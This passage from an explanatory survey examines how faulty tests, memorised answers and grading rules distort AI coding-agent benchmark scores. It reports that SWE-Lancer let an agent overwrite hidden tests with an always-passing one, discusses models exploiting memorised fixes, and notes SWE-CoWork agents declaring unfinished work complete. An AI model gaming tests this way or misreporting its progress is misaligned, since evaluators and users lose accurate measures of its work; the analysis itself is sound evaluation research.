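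The floor is even less useful for setting time limits. A reference solution is a finished script that may run in a minute, while an agent has to work out what to write, try it and correct it. One and a half times the script's running time is therefore almost useless for estimating how long the agent should take. Buchanan and colleagues accept that any fixed budget is somewhat arbitrary, and they recommend testing how much scores change with it, as OWE-Bench does.

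Adding resources doesn't always help. Buchanan and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task, caffe-cifar-10, in which the agent must build a machine-learning program. When more processor cores were visible, the build ran more steps in parallel and then ran out of memory. The AI company Z.ai fixed this in its own version of the benchmark by making fewer cores visible to the agent.

A limit is fair when agents know about it, it is the same for every agent, and working within it is part of the skill being tested. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) asks agents to make programs run faster on machines with four or eight cores and 4 to 32 GB of memory. The benchmark still counts an attempt if the agent's own work uses up the memory, but excludes it if the model's API or the computing infrastructure fails.

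A container killed by a brief memory spike under strict enforcement can return the same error code, 137, as one in which the agent wrote a very wasteful program, so the two cases can be hard to tell apart. Evaluators also treat infrastructure failures differently. Gupta and colleagues count all of them as failed attempts, while Buchanan and colleagues left them out of their analysis of failures, although they made up about 27% of the original attempts. This choice can affect scores as much as the amount of memory does. With the 5.8% error rate from Anthropic's strictest setting, an agent that solved 60% of all its attempts would score 63.7% if the evaluator excluded the errors.

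## Audits that found faulty tasks and memorised answers, 2025 to 2026

A task can fail a correct solution because its memory limits are tight or because its tests require something that the instructions never mention. Tests can also be too weak and pass work that doesn't solve the problem. In 2026, audits of three well-known agent benchmarks found that between a sixth and a third of the tasks were faulty.

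### High scores for doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use these tests. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and how benchmark makers report results. A benchmark has task validity if agents with the ability it is meant to measure can solve its tasks and other agents can't. It has outcome validity if the grader passes the agents that solved the task and fails the rest.

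The audit applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

In the airline section of tau-bench, 38% of the tasks ask for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader counts the task as solved if the booking records stay the same. An agent that returns an empty response therefore scores 38%, higher than an agent using GPT-4o, which scores about 35%. A real agent's score is inflated by less than 38 points, because it may refuse some of these requests for the right reason. In the retail section, 6% of the tasks have this problem.

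SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, kept its hidden tests in a password-protected archive inside the agent's environment. The password didn't stop an agent from listing the archive's contents and overwriting them, so an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. Zhu and colleagues showed that this was possible, but they didn't show that any published score came from it.

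In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics processors. The benchmark tested the code on random numbers but never varied the size of the arrays or their layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs graded as correct by 31 percentage points.

Scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, were by contrast too low. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues say this lowered a leading open agent's score in that section by 28 points. The real loss was probably smaller, because the broken tasks make up 28% of the section and the agent would have lost 28 points only if it could otherwise have solved all of them.

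### The tasks that o3 kept failing

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and a further team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults:

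| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check work that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole Verified benchmark.

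One faulty task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user's issue asks for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human developer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the project's tests import it by name, but the issue never mentions that name. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with another name, Python can't load the test file, so the solution fails before any test runs. The filter Jimenez and colleagues used against such tests missed this one.

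Another faulty task involves `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The issue describes one bug, which is that the function sometimes misses the solution zero. The original pull request also fixed two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug correctly but fail the tests for the other two problems.

An agent has a better chance of passing this task than the pylint one. A careful agent might notice and fix other problems in the function, but it can't work out the arbitrary name that the pylint task requires from the issue.

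*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gave Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the top five agents on the leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. Applying this 35% rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the five agents had solved gives 10%.

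The two audits differ mainly in how often the reviewers found a fault. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were faulty, that would be 48 tasks, or just under 10% of the benchmark, which matches Epoch AI's upper figure. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 35% and 59%. OpenAI used more reviewers per task, which gave them more chances to spot a problem, and its standard may have been different. Brand and Denain tried to be strict so that their estimate would be an upper bound. Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed" on its benchmark page but still estimates 5% to 10%.

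Both audits concentrated on tasks that agents failed, so neither was designed to find tests that are too easy to pass. Yu and colleagues looked for such tests in an analysis that Zhu and colleagues cite, and found that agents had passed 5.2% of Verified's tasks with incorrect patches.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One Django task requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and it chose to implement the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behavior.

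The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but it still had information that the task was supposed to withhold.

Memorised answers help most when the instructions leave out something the tests require. Suppose an agent that has not memorised the answers solves 90% of well-described tasks and 5% of tasks whose tests require a name the instructions omit. Perfect memory would add 10 points on the well-described tasks and 95 points on the others. As scores rise, a growing share of the unsolved tasks are faulty, so further gains depend increasingly on what a model has seen in training.

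To look for memorized answers more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had each task's reference fix and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details. A judging model rated how much new information each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many.

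The published examples of memorisation vary in strength. When given part of a Django issue title, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the reference fix added. That line wasn't in the old code, so the model must have memorised the fix or made a very good guess. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. But the reference fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the repository that agents receive. The quote shows that the model had memorised some of Astropy's code, but it is weaker evidence that the model had memorised the fix.

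*The SWE-Bench Illusion* tests for memorisation by asking models to name the faulty file from the issue text alone. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on repositories outside SWE-bench. Models can often guess the file, so a correct answer doesn't prove that they have seen the task, but the higher rate on Verified suggests that they know those repositories or tasks unusually well.

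### Familiar code in disguise

These tests show that models have memorised some answers, but not how much this raises their scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the effect by disguising the repositories in Verified. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour or the bug itself. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. The researchers restored the original names in each agent's work before grading it.

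| Model | Original | Disguised | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini result isn't comparable with the others because it covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points. Remembering the text of the issue therefore seems to matter much less than knowing the code.

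Misleading names could make code harder to work with, even for an agent with no memory of it. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved only 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the disguise. Chance could therefore have hidden a fall in the same proportion as on Verified, which would have been four or five tasks.

The number of actions is better evidence. GPT-5.4-mini needed 76% more actions on the disguised version of Verified than on the original, but only 8% more on the disguised new tasks. Most of the extra actions on Verified involved searching and reading code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

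The fall in scores still doesn't measure memorized answers alone. It also reflects lost familiarity with the code, which isn't cheating. Someone who has worked with Django for years would also be slower if every name in it changed. The distinction matters less for a company with private code, because its agents will have neither memorized answers nor familiarity with the code. A score on famous public repositories is therefore likely to be too optimistic for that company.

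### Scores above the apparent ceiling

If no agent could pass the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, the highest possible score on Verified would be 83.6%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had expected scores to level off well below 100% and hadn't been sure 93.9% was possible. By September, Vals AI had measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5.

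Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. By the same calculation, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 passed at least 64 and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 63. GLM 5.3 Flash, which cost about two cents per task, scored 92.0% and passed at least 42.

One possible explanation is that many of these tasks were always solvable. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible, and o3 may have solved some in a few of its 64 runs. A more thorough model could pass the SymPy task by fixing all three problems. But even if Claude Opus 5 passed all 33 faulty tasks that don't require a particular implementation, it must also have passed at least 34 of the 49 that do.

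Some of those 34 may have been lucky or well-informed guesses. OpenAI accepts that a model might think of writing a function like `get_annotation`, and models trained on a lot of open-source code probably learn how its developers tend to name things. The reviewers may also have called some tests too strict when most good solutions would pass them.

Memorized answers would explain the result more easily. All of these tasks are public, along with their fixes and tests, and GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 that were nearly impossible. OpenAI's report on the audit may have made memorization more likely, since it prints the function name missing from the pylint task.

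Agents could also have looked up the fixes during the test. SWE-bench's environments no longer include the later version history, but Vals AI doesn't state whether its agents have internet access.

Repairs to the benchmark probably explain little. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench's developers have fixed many problems over time, but the ones it describes involve network access and incompatible software, and fixing those wouldn't help an agent guess a function's name.

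An online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company tried to check its own scores for memorization. A Claude model read each patch and estimated the probability that it came from memory, looking for copied code and distinctive comments but ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If any model's patch for a task looked memorized, Anthropic removed the task from every model's score. *Benchmark Contamination*, a companion page, reports that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over the other models however strict the filter was. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic also screened for memorized tasks when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

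This is good evidence that copied patches don't explain Mythos Preview's lead, but weaker evidence about the ceiling, because a model could remember only the name `edit_only` and write the rest of the code itself. Its patch would look original, yet the name alone can be enough to pass an unfair test.

Memory therefore probably accounts for a good part of the success on the 49 over-strict tasks, but no published experiment shows how much. The best model in Chen and colleagues' study scored 72.8% on the original tasks, so testing the newest models on the study's disguised repositories would be useful. Until someone does, the 97% is evidence that these models can do nearly all of the sound tasks in Verified, but not that they would fix 97% of similar bugs in code they had never seen.

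### Strict tests and weak tests in SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's test for memorised answers had found fewer and milder cases on Pro, where no model had reproduced a complete reference fix.

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and investigated each repository several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five experienced software engineers judged each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

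OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups:

- tests that require details of the implementation that the instructions don't give;
- instructions that leave out requirements which the tests check and an agent couldn't reasonably infer;
- tests that check too little of the requested work;
- instructions that point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The estimate could be too low, because OpenAI reports no human review of the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. It could also be too high if knowing that a task had been flagged made engineers more likely to find fault with it. OpenAI tried to limit this bias by having them form their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result, because its competitor Anthropic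 held the record score on Pro.

Broken tasks can lower a score, when an over-strict test rejects correct work, or raise it, when a weak test checks too little and accepts unfinished work. Finding that 30% of tasks are broken therefore doesn't mean that every score is 30% too low. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The two reviews disagree more about this fault than about any other.

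In May 2026, Datacurve measured how often Pro's tests reject correct patches and accept wrong ones. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company had ten combinations of models and settings each attempt 30 random Pro tasks three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the patches it judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those it judged wrong.

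With these two rates, the published score depends on how good the agent really is. If an agent writes a correct patch for a share *t* of the tasks, then

published score = 0.76*t* + 0.085(1 − *t*)

| Correct patches | Published score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15.3% |
| 26% | 26.1% |
| 50% | 42.3% |
| 90% | 69.3% |
| 100% | 76.0% |

Faulty tests raise the scores of agents below about 26% and lower the scores of agents above it. They also narrow the gaps between agents, as in the original SWE-bench, so two agents with true scores of 50% and 90% appear 27 points apart instead of 40.

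Datacurve has an interest in these results because it makes DeepSWE, a rival benchmark. It found that DeepSWE's tests rejected only 1.1% of correct patches and accepted only 0.3% of wrong ones. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks that Datacurve's programmers wrote from scratch, with hand-written tests that check what the code does and don't require a particular implementation. That design should produce fewer errors than tests taken from old pull requests. The size of the measured difference depends on a judging model that Datacurve chose and on 30 tasks from each benchmark. The 900 attempts per benchmark add less precision than they seem to, because attempts at a task with a faulty test tend to fail for the same reason. If each task's tests rejected either all correct patches or none, the standard error on the 24% would be about 8 percentage points.

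OpenAI's audit partly supports Datacurve's figure. Excluding weak tests from the engineers' 34.1% leaves about 25% of Pro's tasks with faults that could cause correct work to be rejected. If those tasks were impossible, no agent could score above about 75%, but Anthropic has since reported a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. As on Verified, agents are passing many tasks that careful reviewers called broken, and the possible reasons are the same.

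### Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0

Benchmark makers usually remove faulty tasks, as OpenAI did when it created SWE-bench Verified. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired those tasks in version 2.1 instead of removing them.

Some of the 28 tasks had more than one fault. In 16, the instructions and tests didn't match. Twelve had stopped working properly because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory.

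AI agents gathered evidence about each task, including past attempts and public complaints, and suggested repairs. People made the final decisions. The agents flagged 35 tasks, and people eventually repaired 20 of them, along with eight that the agents had missed. The method is useful for deciding which tasks to check first, but not reliable enough to find every fault.

The repairs changed some tasks completely. These are the average solve rates over all the agents tested:

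| Task | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The five tasks with large gains account for 63% of the total change. The old tests had often rejected correct solutions to these tasks. In overfull-hbox, the fault had raised scores because a broken setup left the grader with no correct answer to compare against, so it accepted bad work. Solve rates rose on 17 of the repaired tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one, although chance could explain many of the smaller changes.

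These changes raised agents' scores on the whole benchmark by an average of about 4 points. The largest gain was 12 points, and the two weakest agents' scores fell. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them did little for agents that could rarely solve hard tasks.

The Chinese company Z.ai had already released its own repaired version. Where the instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai usually changed the instructions to state what the tests required. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Both changes make the task fair, but Z.ai's also makes it easier by telling the agent part of the answer. An agent can therefore score differently on the two versions, even on tasks that both teams fixed.

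### A stable ranking with unsettled neighbors

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a combination of model and scaffold, on both versions of the benchmark. The rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 means the same order. No agent moved more than three places.

The formula for this correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

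where *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the number of places that each one moved. For 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved one or two places.

A high rank correlation gives very little information about the order of agents ranked next to each other. If the agents ranked first and second swapped places, as did those ranked third and fourth, and so on through 17th and 18th, nine comparisons between neighbors would be reversed, but the correlation would still be 0.984. It stays high because the strongest agents are still far above the weakest, and this group ranged from GPT-5.5 to small open models.

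Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code climbed three places after the repairs, gaining over 7 points more than the general trend. GPT-5.4 in Codex gained less than the trend. With extended time limits, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on the repaired version and overtook GPT-5.4, whose result barely changed.

Some of these changes in rank are probably due to chance, because the agents had to attempt the tasks again. Buchanan and colleagues don't report how much the ranking would change between two sets of runs on the same version, so nobody can tell how many of the changes came from the repairs.

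Agents' ranking on Terminal-Bench 2.0 stayed stable despite faults in nearly a third of the tasks, so the benchmark could still separate strong agents from weak ones. The same may not be true of other benchmarks. The faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0 affected most agents similarly, whereas memorized answers could help one developer's models much more than another's.

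## Stricter grading and fuller working environments, 2026

Even tests without faults leave out much of what a software project's maintainers (the people who decide what goes into its code) look for in a change. A patch can fix the bug and pass every test, but maintainers may still reject it because it duplicates an existing function, ignores the project's style or breaks something that no test covers. Agents therefore score lower when their patches are judged by a maintainer's standard instead of by tests. They also score lower when they have to find their own materials in a realistic workplace.

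### What maintainers rejected

The 18 tasks in METR's 2025 study came from two large open-source projects and had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't work properly despite passing. METR roughly estimates that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four mergeable, so the agent's work could still save time.

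The reviewers in that study weren't maintainers, and they had no human patches for comparison. METR (2026) corrected both problems. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of those patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

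The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged every one of them at the time. METR uses this figure to allow for arbitrary rejections:

adjusted rate = acceptance rate/0.68

An agent with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the tests gave scores 24.2 points above the adjusted rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps together imply these approximate averages for the five models:

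| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% |
| Passed the tests and the maintainers' review | 23% |
| The same, adjusted for rejected human patches | 33% |

The adjustment is uncertain. The 68% is based on 47 human patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's margin of error doesn't include. If the true figure were 55%, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would be about 30. The maintainers may also have recognized some human patches as code already in their projects. If so, 68% is too high for a fair comparison and the adjusted figures somewhat understate the agents' performance, though some gap would remain even then.

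Other conditions both helped and hurt the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. But the agents had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

Bad style was one common reason for rejection, but some patches failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and its successors may do better. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. That difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if only the leading model of each period is included,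 so the study doesn't establish whether the gap is widening.

### A maintainer's judgment as a list of rules

Maintainers can't review every patch by every new model, so Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had them write down their standards in advance for its benchmark, FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each.

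Every task has a rubric with two kinds of criteria. Blockers check for faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change, such as wrong behavior or edits to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of the rubric that it satisfies. Lu and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of patches that pass every blocker.

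Ordinary hidden tests check much of the behavior. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they must fail, since a test that passes before the fix can't detect the bug. Automatic checks limit how many files and lines the patch may change. A language model judges the patch's style and design.

The most unusual part of FrontierCode is mutagent, a tool for handling over-strict tests. Such tests are common in pull requests because, as OpenAI notes, their tests exist to validate one specific change. Mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests, or the code around them, to match the agent's choices, such as the name it gave a new function.

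Cognition claims that this makes its grader far more accurate than its rivals'. Lu and colleagues describe the same 81% figure in two ways, as a lower false-positive rate than SWE-bench Pro's and as fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. These measures differ because a grader can reduce false positives by rejecting more patches, including good ones. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

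### How hard tasks make low scores

FrontierCode has three nested task sets. Claude Opus 4.8 led on all of them when the benchmark came out in June 2026, and Kimi K2.6 was the best open model. The last two rows below were derived from the published scores by subtraction. They are approximate because Lu and colleagues report each score at the model's best reasoning effort, which may differ between sets.

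| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 51.8% | 37% |
| Hardest 100 | 34.3% | 16% |
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Middle 50 | About 55% | About 28% |
| Easiest 50 | About 87% | About 79% |

The grading rules are the same in every row. The best model scores about 87% on a third of the benchmark, so its 13.4% score, read alone, would wrongly suggest that agents almost never write acceptable code. The choice of task set also changes Opus 4.8's apparent lead, from 1.4 times Kimi's score on all 150 tasks to 3.5 times on the hardest 50.

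Chance can exaggerate such gaps if the benchmark's makers use models' results to identify the hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 150 equally difficult tasks and attempts each one five times. The 50 tasks with the fewest successes will have a solve rate of about 27%, and the 50 with the most will have about 73%. In a new set of runs, both groups would return to 50%. FrontierCode's range of 13% to 87% is much wider, so its tasks clearly differ in difficulty. But a set chosen for low scores will usually look somewhat harder than it is.

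Selecting tasks by difficulty can also bias the ranking. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of office work with simulated colleagues, includes only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. Three of those four models are among the eleven ranked, and the researchers acknowledge that this may favor the other eight.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced the earlier versions in October. It gives scores on both versions for eight models, each at its best reasoning effort. The last column divides the newer score by the older one:

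| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0. That is lower than Opus 5.5's 54.6% on version 1.1, but it doesn't show a decline because the two versions are different tests. On average, the reference solutions in 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in 1.1, and the codebases are larger. The tasks come from 55% more projects and include more security and performance work.

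The tasks also have 43% more blockers, which can lower scores sharply even if each blocker is no harder than before. Suppose an agent clears each blocker 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would clear every blocker on 48% of tasks with seven blockers (0.9⁷) but only 35% of tasks with ten (0.9¹⁰). An agent that clears each one 95% of the time falls less, from 70% to 60%. More blockers therefore lower all scores and widen the relative gap between strong and weak agents. In the actual results, Opus 5.5 kept five sixths of its score and Kimi K3 kept only two fifths, so multiplying by a fixed number can't convert scores from one version to the other.

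Cognition released its own model, SWE-2, in September. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's score on version 1.1, which was within one point of Claude Fable 5.1's at a much lower cost. On the new version, SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models above. This drop is evidence that Cognition did not tune the grader to favor SWE-2, though the company has an interest in the outcome because it both designs the test and sells one of the models tested.

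The scores also reflect the scaffolds in which the models ran. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition used various scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin. In version 1.1, an attempt also scored zero if the model consulted pages containing the solution.

### Two solve rates from one set of attempts

Comparing FrontierCode with an older benchmark involves both different tasks and a different grader, whereas Senior SWE-Bench applies two grading standards to the same attempts. It has 100 tasks from twelve open-source projects, and every model uses mini-SWE-agent.

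A "basic" solve has to pass the prepared tests and, on feature tasks, a second set that an AI agent writes for the individual solution. A "tasteful" solve must also clear four checks of quality. Snorkel AI gives the thresholds:

- more than half of the task's rubric;
- less than twice the allowed bloat, a measure of unnecessary code;
- more than 2 out of 5 for following the project's practices;
- more than 2 out of 5 for quality compared with an expert's solution.

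The thresholds are low, and agents still lose a large part of their scores. In these results from Snorkel AI, the last column divides the tasteful rate by the basic one:

| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of basic solves that are tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
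| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |

The stricter standard changes the models' ranking. Gemini 4 Argon leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 12.2 points on basic solves but trails it by 2.8 points on tasteful ones. Argon therefore loses about 15 points more than Opus 4.8, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance for a pair chosen in advance, but with 23 models on the leaderboard, a few pairs will differ this much by chance. Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra is well within the margin of error on both measures.

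The tasteful rate is useful because it can show progress that tests alone would miss. Claude Opus 4.8 has a slightly lower basic rate than Claude Opus 4.7, but its tasteful rate is 12 points higher.

Senior SWE-Bench also omits the long written requirements that SWE-bench Pro's tests depend on. One of its bug reports uses 549 characters to describe a database backlog that grows for hours until someone restarts the system, while an example from Pro runs to 5,888 characters. Short instructions are fair only if the grader accepts any reasonable implementation. For feature tasks, an agent handles this by writing tests for each solution. Before using a task, Snorkel AI has that agent grade the reference solution and an empty change three times each, and rejects the task unless all six verdicts are correct.

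### Most of the requirements or all of them

A benchmark can also become stricter by giving no credit for unfinished work. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a November study led by Xinping Lei. It placed 11 models in a simulated software company and gave them 101 assignments, each in a different repository. In each assignment, 26 simulated colleagues held parts of the requirements, some of which conflicted.

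The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. These figures are compatible. If an assignment has six independent requirements and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, it meets all six about 7.5% of the time:

0.65⁶ ≈ 0.075

Real requirements aren't independent. A single mistake, such as a wrong database design or code that doesn't compile, can fail several of them together. Assignments also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent meets 90% of the requirements in the easy half of the assignments and 40% in the hard half. The average is still 65%, but the agent now completes about 27% of the assignments, nearly all of them easy ones:

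(0.9⁶ + 0.4⁶)/2 ≈ 0.27

An average test score alone isn't enough to work out a completion rate. An agent that averages 65% could complete 65% of its assignments, if it gets each one entirely right or entirely wrong, or none of them, if every assignment contains one requirement it can't meet.

When the SWE-CoWork researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start, the models' test scores rose by about 16 points, but they completed no more assignments. If each assignment had six independent requirements, raising the chance of meeting each one from 63% to 79% would have raised completion from about 6% to 24%, or by about 18 of the 101 assignments. The lack of any increase suggests that most assignments contained at least one difficult requirement that the agents couldn't meet even with better information.

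Lei's team blames the whole process of gathering requirements, reconciling them, building the change and checking it. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleagues but obtained only 64% of the requirements they held. Agents also reported work as finished too early, and 31% of the requirements they declared complete failed their tests. The colleagues were simulated, however, and *CoworkerBench*, which also uses simulated colleagues, notes that they may be more patient and cooperative than people, in which case a real office would be harder.

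All-or-nothing scores suit users who want to hand over an assignment without checking the result. They are less useful for comparing weak agents, because most of the scores are near zero. On the programming benchmark of Vrdoljak and colleagues, four of the seven models score between 32% and 40% with partial credit, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly ahead of the other three. Only 1% to 4% of these four models' runs earn full credit, too few to distinguish the models.

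Vrdoljak and colleagues chose a compromise. Failing a blocker caps the score instead of reducing it to zero, for example at 60%. A few conditions, which they call gates, do reduce it to zero, such as leaving the project's own tests unaltered:

- any gate fails: score = 0
- a blocker fails: score = the smaller of the weighted sum and the cap
- otherwise: score = the weighted sum

A patch that satisfies 85% of a rubric by weight but fails one blocker scores 85% under a plain weighted rubric, 60% under the rule of Vrdoljak and colleagues, and zero under FrontierCode. Each rule is reasonable for some purpose. For example, a developer who plans to finish the work by hand would value the patch at much more than zero.

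### A folder of nine files or a company of 775

SWE-CoWork's agents had to collect information as well as use it. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) isolated the effect of having to collect it. They rebuilt the files of a real pharmaceutical company, with all names and records disguised. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events there, such as assessing a product's shelf life.

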